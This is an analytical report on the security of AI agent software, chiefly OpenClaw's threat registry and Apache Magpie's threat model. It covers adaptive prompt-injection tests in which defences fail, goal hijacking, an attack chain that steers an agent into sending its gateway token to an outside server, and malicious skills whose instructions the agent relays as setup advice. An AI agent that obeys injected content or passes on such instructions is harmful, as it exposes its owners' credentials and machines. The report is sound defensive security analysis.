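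OpenClaw's recommendation R-002 calls for a sandbox for skills. NemoClaw separates the gateway from the process that runs tools, but the average success rate of attacks against it was only 1.8 points lower than against OpenClaw. OpenClaw's maintainers could build a similar separation, mark R-002 as done and leave most of the risk in place. R-002 would be easier to check if it named the attacks that the sandbox has to stop.

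### Tests of prompt-injection defences

The result of testing a prompt-injection defence depends greatly on whether the attacker adapts to it. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a language model rewrites an attack to get past a particular defence. PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o mini, but 28% of the adaptive attacks got through. A registry could truthfully report either result as a test of PIGuard, so an entry has to specify whether the attacks were fixed or adaptive.

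*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites an earlier test of twelve published defences that tried to stop the model from accepting malicious instructions. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but attackers who knew the defences raised the rate above 90% for most of them. Other defences restrict what the agent can do after the model accepts a malicious instruction, and the paper warns that these had mostly been tested only against fixed attacks. *AutoDojo* gives some reason for optimism, because several system-level defences still protected the agent from its adaptive attacks.

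A third test supports the same conclusion. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that worked was a filter in ordinary code that checked each reply before the user received it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, the attackers were trying to extract secrets from the model's replies. A filter on replies wouldn't stop an agent from deleting files or sending a secret through another tool.

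OpenClaw's markers around fetched content work only if the model follows them, so these tests give little reason to consider them strong protection. A limit on where the agent can send data, such as the proposed R-007, wouldn't depend on the model's behavior in that way.

### Tools that claim to cover all ten OWASP risks

Some security tools claim to cover every entry in OWASP's agentic Top 10. Goal hijacking, the first entry, is a good test of what such a claim means, because a common cause is prompt injection, which no tool reliably prevents.

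| Tool | Overall claim | Answer to goal hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's toolkit | All ten covered | Rules that check each action |
| SecureClaw | All ten covered | Rules for the agent and monitoring |
| HUMMBL | 10/10 | A switch that stops the agent |
| Aegis | Graded by risk | Detection of known injection patterns, rated "Partial" |

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) presents the toolkit as the first to address all ten OWASP agentic risks, and Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Top 10* marks each one "Covered". For goal hijacking, the evidence is an example in which a read-only rule stops an agent from deleting a database. The rule would limit the damage, but the attacker would still control the agent's goal.

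Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* is much more informative. It states that the toolkit doesn't detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning, or connect a series of permitted actions that together cause harm. For example, an agent allowed to read a database and post to Slack could publish the customer list. If a developer installs the toolkit but forgets to load any rules, it allows every action while the dashboard still shows the agent as "governed", so the running software can give false assurance just as a document can.

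Microsoft rates the toolkit's coverage of two very similar risks differently on two OWASP lists. On the agentic list, it marks goal hijacking as covered. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* compares the toolkit with another OWASP Top 10, for the protocol that connects agents to outside tools, and claims full coverage of seven risks and partial coverage of three. One of the three is "Intent Flow Subversion", in which planted instructions change an agent's reasoning during a task.

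The tests that Microsoft cites don't show whether the toolkit works either. The launch post mentions more than 9,500 software tests, which aren't attacks. *Securing MCP* does describe an internal attack test with 60 prompts, 45 of them hostile. With only written safety instructions to protect the agent, 26.67% led to a violation. Microsoft gives no matching figure with the toolkit switched on, so the test shows the need for a defence but not the toolkit's effect. Microsoft describes its separate mapping to OWASP's LLM list as an internal self-assessment, not an outside audit.

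Adversa AI's *OpenClaw attacks* (2026) claims that SecureClaw, an add-on for OpenClaw, covers all ten OWASP categories but only 10 of 14 ATLAS techniques for agents. The company lists prompt injection among the exceptions and calls it an unsolved problem for the whole industry. Yet it classifies its own example of a malicious web page as goal hijacking, which it counts as covered.

HUMMBL's *Security Coverage* supports its 10/10 score with 927 software tests, including 27 for the switch HUMMBL uses against goal hijacking. A switch can stop a hijacked agent only after someone or something has noticed the attack. Aegis looks for more than 85 injection patterns, which is arguably a more direct defense, but its developers rate that defense "Partial". A buyer who compared only the total scores would prefer HUMMBL, even though it defines coverage more loosely.

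FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, links its AI governance framework to only six of the ten risks. It leaves out tool misuse, identity abuse, cascading failures and rogue agents. Readers can at least see which risks they may need other protection against, but FINOS doesn't explain the gaps, so they can't tell whether it has no suitable controls or hasn't yet mapped them.

"Covers all ten" may mean only that someone read ten headings and found a related feature for each. Like a good mitigation table, the claim should include whether each feature is on by default and what share of a known set of attacks gets past it. *ClawKeeper* (2026) describes such a test, with 140 attacks in seven categories against a new OpenClaw add-on and seven existing ones, including SecureClaw. Two people reviewed each run and counted a defence as successful only if it blocked the attack without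 disrupting legitimate work. One add-on, OpenClaw Shield, has a score in only one category, where it stopped 55% of the attacks. ClawKeeper's developers ran the comparison, so someone without a product in it should repeat the test.

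## Keeping the registry current and using it to judge reports

Any change to the code can make a registry entry wrong. OpenClaw's maintainers have revised many entries and the list of recommendations since February 2026, but not the risk matrix or the ATLAS appendix. Apache Magpie's maintainers have written rules for when to revise their threat model. They need such rules more than OpenClaw's maintainers do, because they use the model to decide which vulnerability reports to close.

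### What changed in OpenClaw's registry

| Part of the registry | February 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning of new skills | Seven text patterns | Code scanning, language-model review, VirusTotal |
| Where commands run | "Docker sandbox OR Host" | "Docker sandbox (default) or host" |
| R-001 | Finish the VirusTotal integration | Not listed |
| R-008 | Add cryptographic verification of channels | Grades for senders' identities, built in the core |
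| Where to send proposals | A separate repository | The main project |
| Scope | "Nothing is explicitly out of scope" | Exclusions listed in SECURITY.md |
| Version label | 1.0-draft | 1.0-draft |
| Risk matrix | 13 ratings | The same 13 ratings |
| ATLAS appendix | Nine identifiers | The same nine identifiers |

The biggest improvement is that the marketplace scanner now also checks a skill's code. In February, OpenClaw checked only the skill's name, description, metadata and file paths against the seven patterns. The patterns included words such as "password" and "crypto", so a legitimate password manager could be flagged while malware with a description that avoided them could pass. The maintainers rated this control "Low".

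The February text also explains what happened to R-001. VirusTotal scanning now exists, although it needs a key from the marketplace operator, so the maintainers evidently deleted the recommendation after finishing the integration. They would have given readers more information by marking it "done" instead.

For R-008, the developers built something different from what the maintainers had recommended. OpenClaw's *Initial access (AML.TA0004)* describes four grades of identity (verified, asserted, unverified and mutable, from strongest to weakest). The software grades both the sender and the entry on the owner's allowlist, takes the lower grade, and by default requires at least "asserted". An allowlist entry based on a username that its holder can change would therefore fail, even if the channel had verified the sender. But a sender can still get through without a verified identity, and the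 maintainers keep the residual risk at Medium. They also cite the code changes that added the check.

OpenClaw's separate repository held a second copy of the threat data in a machine-readable format. The available index record dates from 8 February, two days after the repository was created, so it can't show whether anyone maintained that copy later.

### A sandbox default that changed only in the wording

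A reader comparing the two versions would conclude that OpenClaw now runs commands in a container unless the owner chooses otherwise. The maintainers' February recommendation to "Default to sandbox" is gone from the newer version, and the word "default" now appears beside the Docker sandbox.

The settings show otherwise. OpenClaw's *Modes, scope, and backend* lists one setting for when to use a sandbox and another for which technology runs it. The technology defaults to Docker, but sandbox use defaults to "off", which OpenClaw's *Configuration* confirms. A new installation therefore doesn't use a sandbox, except in sessions whose creator has a role that requires one.

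OpenClaw's *Impact (AML.TA0011)* is more precise than the diagram because it calls Docker the "default runtime backend", but it still describes running without a sandbox as the operator's deliberate choice. An owner who accepts the default settings hasn't made that choice and may not know it exists.

This revision made the false assurance worse. In February the diagram showed the container and the host as alternatives, and the recommendation implied that the container was not yet the default. The maintainers could correct the diagram with a few words, such as "host by default, Docker sandbox optional".

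The mistake can also waste researchers' time. A researcher who relies on the diagram might report that commands reach the host on a new installation. Under OpenClaw's security policy, that behaviour is expected for software with one trusted operator, so the maintainers would have grounds to close the report.

### Current entries under an old risk matrix

Entries may have been updated even if their label or table hasn't changed. The current pages for execution, persistence, impact, defence evasion, initial access, and collection and exfiltration contain 18 of the 22 threats. The mitigations or the description of the remaining risk have changed in 11 of those 18 entries since the original February text. The other seven are the same in substance.

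Some of the seven entries haven't changed because the problems they describe remain. OpenClaw still stores tokens in plain text and has no per-sender rate limit. In OpenClaw's *Collection and exfiltration (AML.TA0009, AML.TA0010)*, the maintainers still rate data theft through web requests High because the agent can contact any outside address.

The entry on configuration tampering, however, is out of date. OpenClaw's *Persistence (AML.TA0006)* still rates the residual risk as "Medium - requires local access", although the one-click attack in February showed that tampering does not require local access. It lists file permissions as the only mitigation and omits the guard that the developers added in May to limit which settings an agent can change. The OSV advisory calls that guard the explicit boundary between model and operator.

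The risk matrix has also drifted from the entries. In February, the risk level in the matrix matched the residual risk in the entry for 10 of the 13 rated threats. By November, it matched for eight:

- The two prompt-injection entries no longer give a single level, because the risk depends on the model.
- The entry on malicious skills fell from Critical to High, while the matrix still shows Critical.
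- The entry on evading the marketplace scanner fell from High to Medium, which brought it into agreement with the matrix.

The two lower ratings reflect new layers of scanning rather than a measured fall in harm. OpenClaw's *Defense evasion (AML.TA0007)* attributes the lower rating for scanner evasion to the new scanning. Skills still run with the agent's full powers, and researchers were still finding malicious ones in November.

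The registry doesn't show which parts are current. The February text had a "Last Updated" line, but the maintainers later corrected the pairing times without changing the date. The November index has no such line, so a reader has to check the file's history. A date on each entry would solve this. A script could also build the matrix from the entries to keep the two consistent.

### How Apache Magpie decides when to revise

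Apache Magpie's maintainers tie their threat model to one commit, a saved state of the code, on the main development branch. Few readers will be running exactly that code, because the last release, 0.1.0, is older and the plugin marketplace installs whatever is on the main branch that day. People using either version have to check whether a protection they depend on exists in their copy.

Every significant claim also has a provenance tag, which records where the claim came from.

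| Tag | Basis for the claim | Can it close a report? |
|---|---|---|
| Documented | A file written by a maintainer, cited by location | Yes |
| Maintainer | A recorded answer from a member of the management committee | Yes |
| Assumption | A cautious default that nobody has confirmed | No, under the strict policy Magpie chose |
| Inferred | A reading of the code, or the absence of a feature | No |

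These tags are especially useful when an AI agent helps write the document, as with Magpie's skills for preparing security models. An agent can guess from the code what the developers intended and state the guess as confidently as a decision they had made. The tags keep such a guess from becoming project policy before a person confirms it.

Each assumption or inference leads to a numbered open question. Magpie's maintainers answered 11 of these in November, after checking the code, and three remain open. One of those three concerns a tool that sends code changes to other AI models for review. Some of these models can read files outside the folder they receive, and the project hasn't decided whether to prevent this or disclaim it. Until it does, a person decides how to handle any report about the problem.

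The maintainers also list events that require a revision:

- The project ships a new family of skills, a tool adapter, an enforcement component or an installation method.
- A component changes what it trusts or what it runs outside the sandbox.
- The shipped settings change, or the list of models approved for private text does.
- A report doesn't fit the threat model.
- Someone closes a report on the basis of an inference or assumption.
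- A quarterly attack exercise or a pre-release audit takes place.

The fifth event should never happen under the strict policy, so it helps catch people who break the rule. The sixth event is weaker than it looks because nobody has scheduled the quarterly exercise.

Tying revisions to events suits a project that changes quickly. Magpie's change log shows that the project restructured its threat model on 27 October and revised it again on 5 November to add tools shipped in those nine days. A yearly review would have missed them for months. OpenClaw could adopt just one of these triggers, a change in what a component trusts. Had that trigger been in place, the May fix would have prompted someone to look at the entry on configuration tampering.

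The list still depends on developers noticing that a change counts as a trigger. That is easy when they add a new tool and harder when they make a small edit to what an existing tool trusts.

### The Alpha-Omega rubric

Magpie's threat model follows a 19-section rubric from Alpha-Omega, an initiative that funds security work on open-source software. The rubric covers topics that OpenClaw's maintainers also describe, such as scope and trust boundaries, but its central sections are about what the project promises, what it doesn't promise, and how to judge a report.

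A researcher can't tell from a list of threats which reports a project will accept. OpenClaw's risk matrix, for example, rates direct prompt injection Critical, but the project might still reject a report about it. Under the rubric, the researcher would check whether the attack breaks a promise the project has made.

Magpie had to adapt the rubric because it was written for conventional software. The maintainers kept crashes, information leaks and wrong output as signs of a violation, and added unapproved actions, bypassed checks and code that runs where it shouldn't. They dropped the terms for memory errors, which don't apply to written instructions.

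They also link to Alpha-Omega's rubric instead of copying it. This means they don't have to maintain a copy, but Alpha-Omega could change the rubric without anyone at Magpie noticing.

The programming language Apache Groovy has a draft threat model with a similar design. It uses provenance tags, including "documented" and "inferred", and has a machine-readable companion file, which Magpie hasn't produced yet. The resemblance suggests, but doesn't prove, that Groovy's maintainers used the same rubric.

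Groovy's draft threat model applies to four release lines, from 3.0 to an early version of 6.0. Users can see at once whether it covers their version, but a claim could become wrong partway through a release line. Magpie's model applies to a single commit, which is more exact but less convenient.

Groovy's draft also includes a principle that decides many reports: Groovy exists to run the code it receives, so a script's ability to delete a file isn't a vulnerability. OpenClaw's maintainers take a similar view when an owner asks the agent to run a command. The principle is harder to apply to an agent because a command may come from the owner or from a web page that manipulated the model.

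### One report, three possible outcomes

Magpie's maintainers sort each report by asking a fixed series of questions and stopping at the first match. For example, a researcher might report that the tool connecting Magpie to the issue tracker Jira follows a redirect to another site and sends the operator's access token there.

| Step | Question | Answer for this report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it on the list of known non-findings? | No, the list is empty |
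| 2 | Does it concern an unsupported component? | No, the project supports the Jira tool |
| 3 | Does it need an unsupported configuration? | No |
| 4 | Did a dependency fail although Magpie used it as documented? | No, the fault is in Magpie's own tool |
| 5 | Does the attacker have to control a trusted input? | No, the content of network replies is untrusted |
| 6 | Does the attacker need an excluded ability? | No, network attackers are in scope |
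| 7 | Has the project disclaimed this protection? | No |
| 8 | Does it break a promised protection? | Yes |
| 9 | Has nothing matched? | Not reached |

The report is valid because Magpie guarantees that certain tools, including this one, won't forward credentials to another site on a redirect. It rates a violation Critical. The maintainers work through a similar report about their GitLab tool and reach the same conclusion.

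Now suppose the attack works only if the attacker can break the encryption of a site with a publicly trusted certificate. Magpie excludes attackers with that ability, so the report matches at step 6 and is "out of model". The project closes it without reaching the promise in step 8. Such an attacker, if one existed, could still steal the token, but Magpie has assigned that risk to the certificate system.

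In a third version, the same flaw is in the tool for Forgejo, another code-hosting system. Magpie supports that tool, but the promise about redirects doesn't name it. Nothing matches in the first eight steps, so the result is a "model gap". The report goes to a person, and the gap also triggers a revision of the threat model. The maintainers want the promise to cover every adapter eventually, so they might fix the tool and add it to the list.

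The third outcome protects people who report problems nobody anticipated. Without it, a reviewer could close a report about a stolen Forgejo token on the grounds that Magpie never promised to protect the token.

### When a threat model becomes a reason to reject reports

Projects need a way to reject reports, because mistaken ones take volunteers' time away from real flaws. A written scope also helps researchers, who can check before they start whether the project will consider their work.

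OpenClaw's registry and security policy initially conflicted on scope. The policy had included a heading for exclusions since 30 January, but the registry, dated 4 February, excluded nothing. A researcher who read only the registry could have spent days on an attack that the policy ruled out. The registry now lists the policy as the authority, which resolves the conflict.

Under that policy, reporters have to do much of the sorting themselves. OpenClaw requires them to explain why the exclusions don't apply and to confirm that the attack doesn't rely on hostile operators sharing a gateway. If a report lacks these statements, the maintainers may close it as "invalid" or "no-action". If two ways of running a command apply different checks, the reporter must also show that the difference lets an attacker past an actual barrier, such as an approval or a sandbox. Otherwise the maintainers treat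 the finding as a possible hardening improvement, not a vulnerability.

These rules filter out weak reports, but they favour people who know the policy well. A newcomer who finds a real flaw but submits an incomplete form could get the same answer as someone who found no flaw.

OpenClaw's registry also lists a reporting rule among its current mitigations for direct prompt injection. Under this rule, reports of direct prompt injection are out of scope unless they show a bypass. The rule reduces the maintainers' workload but doesn't stop an attack, so it belongs only in the policy.

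A trust model can also keep reviewers from closing a report too soon. Only the owner could reach the flaw behind the May advisory, so a hasty reviewer might have dismissed the report if OpenClaw's trust model hadn't treated the agent as a separate party.

Magpie's main safeguard against wrong rejection is its regression test, which blocks any change to the threat model that would close a report of a problem the project has fixed. Under a separate rule, each known non-finding must rest on a claim about the same component that is already in the threat model. These entries have particular influence because reviewers check them first. A reporter's failure to supply a working demonstration isn't enough to justify an entry, and neither is an outsider's statement that the behaviour is intended.

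Because reviewers stop at the first match, they may never notice that a report fits both a disclaimer and a promise. They could check step 8 even after an earlier match and send any conflict to a second person. This would add little work at Magpie, which has published no advisories. OpenClaw has published hundreds, so it might have to limit the extra check to reports of serious harm.

### What the OpenSSF baseline asks for

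The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF)'s *Open Source Project Security (OSPS) Baseline* (2025) sets out security requirements for open-source projects at three levels. Level 1 is for any project, Level 2 for code projects with at least two maintainers and a small number of regular users, and Level 3 for code projects with a large number of regular users.

| Level | Requirement in the February 2025 version |
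|---|---|
| 2 | Document the system's design, including all actions and actors |
| 2 | Assess the most likely and most damaging security problems |
| 2 | Publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, with a clear time for a response |
| 3 | Carry out threat modeling and an analysis of the attack surface |
| 3 | Require approval from someone other than the author before merging a change |

A small project can meet Level 2 with a security assessment and no formal threat model. OpenClaw's popularity puts it at Level 3, where threat modeling is required. OpenClaw's promise to look at proposed threats within 48 hours doesn't satisfy the Level 2 rule on response times, which applies to vulnerability reports.

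The threat-modeling requirement applies once a project has made a release, but it doesn't specify how often to repeat the work. It also doesn't require the project to publish the result or accept proposals from outsiders, so a community registry goes beyond the baseline.

OpenClaw's registry could satisfy the requirement and still mislead owners about the sandbox, because the requirement covers doing the analysis but not keeping every published statement correct. Magpie maintains its threat model more carefully, but it currently lets changes into its main branch without a second person's approval, which Level 3 forbids. Its maintainers record this as an open question. Knowing that a project meets the threat-modeling requirement would therefore be little help in choosing between the two.

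### Copies that nobody updates

Open-source licences let other projects copy documentation along with code, and some have copied OpenClaw's threat model. The package moe-reference 1.5.0, which documents the command-line program Albert, includes OpenClaw's February text under OpenClaw's name. In that copy, pairing codes expire after 30 seconds, VirusTotal scanning is "coming soon" and nothing is out of scope. OpenClaw's maintainers have since changed all three statements.

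The package presents the text as reference material, not as a threat model of Albert. But someone who uses it to configure OpenClaw would think a stolen pairing code stops working after half a minute, when it may work for an hour.

Forks create a different problem because their users run different code. A fork called openskynet keeps OpenClaw's security page, including the link to OpenClaw's trust site and the name of OpenClaw's security contact. A user who finds a flaw in the fork's own changes would therefore report it to people who didn't write that code and can't release a fix, and the fork's developers might not hear about it.

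Another fork still has an early version of OpenClaw's *Security Policy*. Under that version, reporters should provide steps to reproduce the problem, an assessment of its impact and, if possible, a small demonstration. It also directs them to OpenClaw's trust page. OpenClaw's later policy calls for more, so a report that follows the fork's instructions could be closed as incomplete.

These three cases show why users shouldn't treat a threat model in a repository as evidence that anyone analysed that repository's code, though they don't show how common such copies are. A fork may have removed a mitigation, added a new channel or never received a later fix. Users can check whether the document names the fork, identifies a version of its code and gives a contact who works on the fork.

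A fork's maintainers could avoid most of this by linking to OpenClaw's registry at the commit they started from and listing what they have changed since. They would also need their own address for vulnerability reports.

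## Testing a registry against recorded attacks

A registry can be up to date and still miss the attacks that matter, so someone has to compare its entries with what has gone wrong. OpenClaw's advisories are the largest record available for this. About half concern parts of the software for which the registry has a clearly matching threat. But advisories describe flaws, and most of those flaws look different from the confirmed criminal attacks on agent software.

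### What the 470 advisories contain

Suwansathit and colleagues studied the advisories that researchers filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. A coordinated audit produced 73 of them by 16 February. Another 150 followed in the last 12 days of that month, while the developers were still fixing the first group, and 247 more came by mid-April.

The team classified each flaw by attack surface (the part of the system where an attacker can reach it) and by the technique an attacker would use. For selected flaws, they also compared the code before and after the fix to find the cause.

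| Attack surface | What it covers | February count | April count | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connections, logins and permissions | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channel input | Messages from chat platforms | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Exec policy | The filter that decides which commands may run | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | File, web and browser tools | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | The sandbox around commands | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
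| Skills and plugins | Installing and loading extensions | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Context window | Text that reaches the model | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host system, model provider, messages between agents | Three small groups | 0 | 6 | 1.3% |
| Total | | 190 | 470 | 100% |

The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with 7 rated Critical and 47 rated High. Three of its advisories, none rated Critical, described flaws that an attacker could combine to get from a single tool call to control of the host computer. The attacker could steer the agent into sending the gateway's access token to an outside server, then use the token to change which commands the owner had approved.

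On the channel surface, OpenClaw has adapters for 15 messaging platforms, and each adapter's developer wrote a separate check on who may message the agent. Many of these checks made the same mistake of relying on a name that users can change. On Nextcloud Talk, for example, every user has a permanent ID and a display name, and OpenClaw accepted either, so a stranger who took a permitted person's display name could give the agent orders. On Telegram, OpenClaw accepted usernames, which one person can give up and another can claim.

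One of OpenClaw's own tests had confirmed that matching by Telegram username worked. When the developers fixed the flaw, they reversed the test's expected result. They also wrote a repair tool that replaces usernames in existing settings with permanent IDs, because owners who had used names would otherwise have lost access.

The exec policy evaluated each command by its text, but the program that runs a command can interpret the same text differently. This mismatch caused three bypasses, which the developers fixed as separate bugs between 22 and 24 February.

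### How much of this the registry covers

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between these advisories and the 22 threats in OpenClaw's registry. The estimate below is a rough matching by surface, made without reading all 470 advisories. A surface matches plainly if a threat in the registry describes its main kind of flaw, and partly if the registry covers only some of its kinds of flaw.

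| Match | Surfaces | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Channel input, exec policy, skills and plugins, context window | 235 | 50% |
| Partial | Gateway, tool dispatch | 190 | 40% |
| None | Container boundary and the three small groups | 45 | 10% |

The plain matches are the threats of sender spoofing, approval bypass, malicious skills and prompt injection.

For the gateway, the registry covers stolen tokens and intercepted pairing codes, but not callers who use functions they aren't authorized to use. For tool dispatch, it covers manipulated tool arguments and exhausted resources, but not access to files outside a permitted folder or an outsider taking over the agent's browser.

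None of the 22 threats covers escaping from the container. OpenClaw had passed container settings to Docker without checking them, so a harmful setting could undo the isolation. The fix added 691 lines of code, including a new module that checks the settings. A generous reader could count such escapes as "unauthorized command execution", which would move 39 advisories into the partial group and leave only six unmatched.

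One of those six involves messages between agents. OpenClaw stored messages sent from one session to another as though the user had typed them, so an attacker who had steered one session could give instructions to others. The developers now label each message with its origin. Session isolation is one of the five boundaries in the registry's diagram, but none of the registry's threats describes this way of crossing it.

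The result depends heavily on how partial matches are counted. Coverage is 50% if each partial match counts as zero, 70% if it counts as half, and 90% if it counts in full. A project that reported "90% coverage" without stating its rule for partial matches would give false assurance.

The comparison is at least partly a test of foresight, because OpenClaw's maintainers published the same 22 threats on 8 February and 397 of the 470 advisories date from after 16 February. The share of advisories that plainly matched a threat barely changed, from 49% of the 190 in the February count to 51% of the 280 added by April. However, the maintainers may already have known about some of the later flaws, since projects receive reports privately before publishing them.

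### Why matching by surface flatters the registry

A registry entry that matches a surface doesn't describe every flaw found there. Suwansathit and colleagues analyzed the channel surface in detail using the 35 advisories from the February count. Thirteen involved changeable identities, which the sender spoofing threat clearly describes. Ten involved automated notifications that OpenClaw accepted without properly checking who sent them, which is arguably spoofing too. The other 12 involved adapters that leaked credentials or let injected content through.

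If only the spoofing entry counted, it would match 13 to 23 of those 35 advisories (37% to 66%). Applying those rates to all 119 channel advisories would reduce the plain matches from 235 to between 160 and 194, and overall coverage from 50% to between 34% and 41%. Matches on the other surfaces would probably fall too if someone read every advisory.

A match also doesn't mean that the listed mitigation helped. For both sender spoofing and approval bypass, the main protection is a list of permitted people or commands. Many of the advisories on those surfaces describe errors in how OpenClaw checked such a list, so owners were relying on a faulty check even though the maintainers had identified the right threat.

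The registry lists resource exhaustion as a threat and recommends limiting how many messages each sender may send. That limit wouldn't prevent the problem described in seven advisories in the February count. Those advisories concerned tools that set aside memory before checking the size of the data, so a single oversized file could cause the problem.

### Do the ratings agree with the record?

For the four plainly matched surfaces, the registry's likelihood ratings run almost exactly opposite to the number of advisories.

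| Surface | Advisories | Main matching threat | Likelihood in the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel input | 119 | Sender spoofing | Low |
| Exec policy | 77 | Approval bypass | Medium |
| Skills and plugins | 28 | Malicious skills | High |
| Context window | 11 | Direct prompt injection | High |

Sender spoofing has the lowest possible likelihood rating, but a changeable sender identity was the most common cause in the detailed channel analysis. Direct prompt injection is at the top of the risk matrix, although all context window issues together account for only 2.3% of advisories.

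The maintainers can reasonably reply that the low count of prompt injection advisories doesn't show whether injection is rare or common. OpenClaw excludes reports that show only prompt injection and no bypass of a boundary, so most successful injections can never become advisories. The 11 advisories cover narrower problems. Four of them, for example, concern places where outside text, such as a Slack channel's description, entered the prompt without anyone having treated it as dangerous.

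Advisory counts measure how many flaws people found, not how many attacks occurred. One design mistake repeated in 15 adapters can produce 13 advisories, while a marketplace full of malicious skills may produce none because each skill uses OpenClaw as designed. The counts also depend on where researchers choose to look. The exec policy had the most advisories in February but was third by April, although its total had grown by 31.

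These replies defend the high rating for prompt injection better than the low rating for sender spoofing. No reporting rule hid spoofing flaws, and anyone could have predicted them by checking which names each platform lets users change. The advisories don't show that criminals used these flaws, so "Low" could still be a correct forecast of attacks. But the maintainers gave no evidence for that rating, and it was a poor guide to where the code was weak.

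The problem also came back after the first fixes. NixOS, a Linux project that tracks flaws in the packages it distributes, lists a flaw that let a WhatsApp group's ID pass a check meant for individual senders. It affected versions from 2026.3.22 until the fix in 2026.6.6, so it seems to have entered the code after the developers had dealt with display names elsewhere. The exec policy also had a similar problem again. According to GitLab's *GHSA-j472-gf56-x589* (2026), a July advisory, the filter could miss shortened forms of an option in PowerShell, a Windows command language.

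### What users and developers report

Advisories leave out most problems with how people set up the software. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) looked for these problems in more than 25,000 posts on 13 Reddit forums and in 358 issues labelled as security-related in OpenClaw's GitHub repository.

Two language models filtered the posts, and the researchers kept the 1,218 that both flagged. Human annotators then read these and kept 162. In an earlier check on 200 posts, the combined filter missed no relevant post, but 92 of the 100 posts it selected were irrelevant. The annotators also rejected almost half of the GitHub issues, leaving 180. A project that counted its "security" labels would therefore find nearly twice as many concerns as the researchers did.

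The team matched the remaining reports to CWE, MITRE's list of software weaknesses, and found 521 weaknesses of 59 types. The reports averaged about 1.5 weaknesses each, so 521 isn't the number of incidents. Most of the weaknesses involved access control, exposed private data, injection and unsafe execution. Akhond and colleagues also state that a CWE label doesn't mean they confirmed the weakness was exploitable.

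One example of what this record adds is a Reddit post describing a gateway open to outsiders, a disabled sandbox, passwords stored in plain text, and too little logging.

- The registry includes the discovery of exposed gateways, but without a risk rating.
- Its diagram wrongly presents the sandbox as the default.
- It covers unencrypted tokens, with encryption still only a recommendation.
- It has no threat about missing logs.

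Someone who read only the advisories might have missed all four of these gaps, because software that follows an unsafe setting is working as designed.

The researchers also collected 543 suggestions for protecting OpenClaw and grouped them into seven strategies. The registry's numbered recommendations include counterparts to five of these: isolation, human approval, network limits, care with credentials and supply chain checks. They include none for the other two, monitoring and giving tools less access. Both would be reasonable additions to the registry, though popular advice isn't necessarily effective.

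### What each count leaves out

Counts of OpenClaw flaws vary by source. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, collected 602 advisories published by 15 May, of which 446 had code they could use. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) reports 629 in GitHub's reviewed database on 23 September, more than for any other project. The two totals can't be read as a trend, because GitHub's reviewers don't necessarily include every advisory a project publishes.

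Counting CVE numbers gives a lower total than counting advisories. Gooding (2026), in *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking*, reports that OpenClaw published more than 200 advisories within three weeks of becoming famous, but only some had a CVE number. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, cite public trackers with just over 100 advisories in April, when Suwansathit and colleagues had 470. Some databases can instead lead to overcounting. Corgea, a security vendor, lists several OpenClaw entries titled "Duplicate Advisory", so a careless count would include some advisories twice.

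More searching also finds more flaws. In *AGENTLENS*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to find 44 flaws in five other open-source agents and confirmed each by triggering it. A short list of advisories may therefore only mean that nobody has looked for flaws.

| Record | What it counts | What it tends to miss | What can inflate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project advisories | Flaws the project accepted and published | Prompt injection alone, malicious skills, unsafe settings | One cause repeated in many components |
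| CVE databases | Flaws with a CVE number | Advisories without a number | Duplicate entries |
| Forum posts and issues | Problems that people noticed and described | Thefts that nobody noticed | Worries that nobody tested |
| Marketplace scans | Suspicious uploads | Skills that evade the scanners, and the number of victims | Broad definitions of "suspicious" |
| Lists of exploited flaws | Flaws that attackers have used | Attacks that need no software flaw | Little, because each entry needs evidence |

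These records have different gaps. Malicious skills hardly appear in advisories but dominate marketplace scans, and unsafe settings appear mainly in forum posts. A coverage figure based on one record therefore reflects only the threats that appear in it, so a project should use at least two.

### Attacks that criminals have carried out

ClawHavoc, the wave of malicious skills on ClawHub, is the best-documented criminal campaign against OpenClaw's users. Li and colleagues explain that the published totals differ so much because the count rose as the investigation widened.

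Suwansathit and colleagues analyzed a malicious skill that posed as a stock price tool but had no financial functions. Its instructions told users to first install a helper program, which was malware hosted on another site. The agent passed this on as ordinary setup advice, and the user was meant to run the download.

The registry's entry on malicious skills describes this attack well, but the mitigations it lists don't fit the attack well. Even a scanner that read every file would have found no malware in this skill. The project's most urgent recommendation, a sandbox for skills, wouldn't have stopped the attack either, because the user ran the malware outside OpenClaw. A review that flags any skill whose instructions tell users to download a program from elsewhere would address the cause more directly.

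Other confirmed attacks used ordinary software flaws. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. On 25 March 2026 it added a flaw in Langflow, which *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (Paganini, 2026) describes as a popular tool for building agent workflows. A publicly accessible part of Langflow ran code from anyone without isolating it. The listing, as copied in the public vulnerability database GCVE (2026), set a deadline of 8 April to apply the vendor's remedy or stop using the product.

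Langflow's developers had already fixed a similar flaw by requiring a login for another part of the program, according to MITRE's *CVE 2026 33017*. That fix left a second route to running code open. A registry entry for "a stranger can run code without logging in" could have prompted them to check every route.

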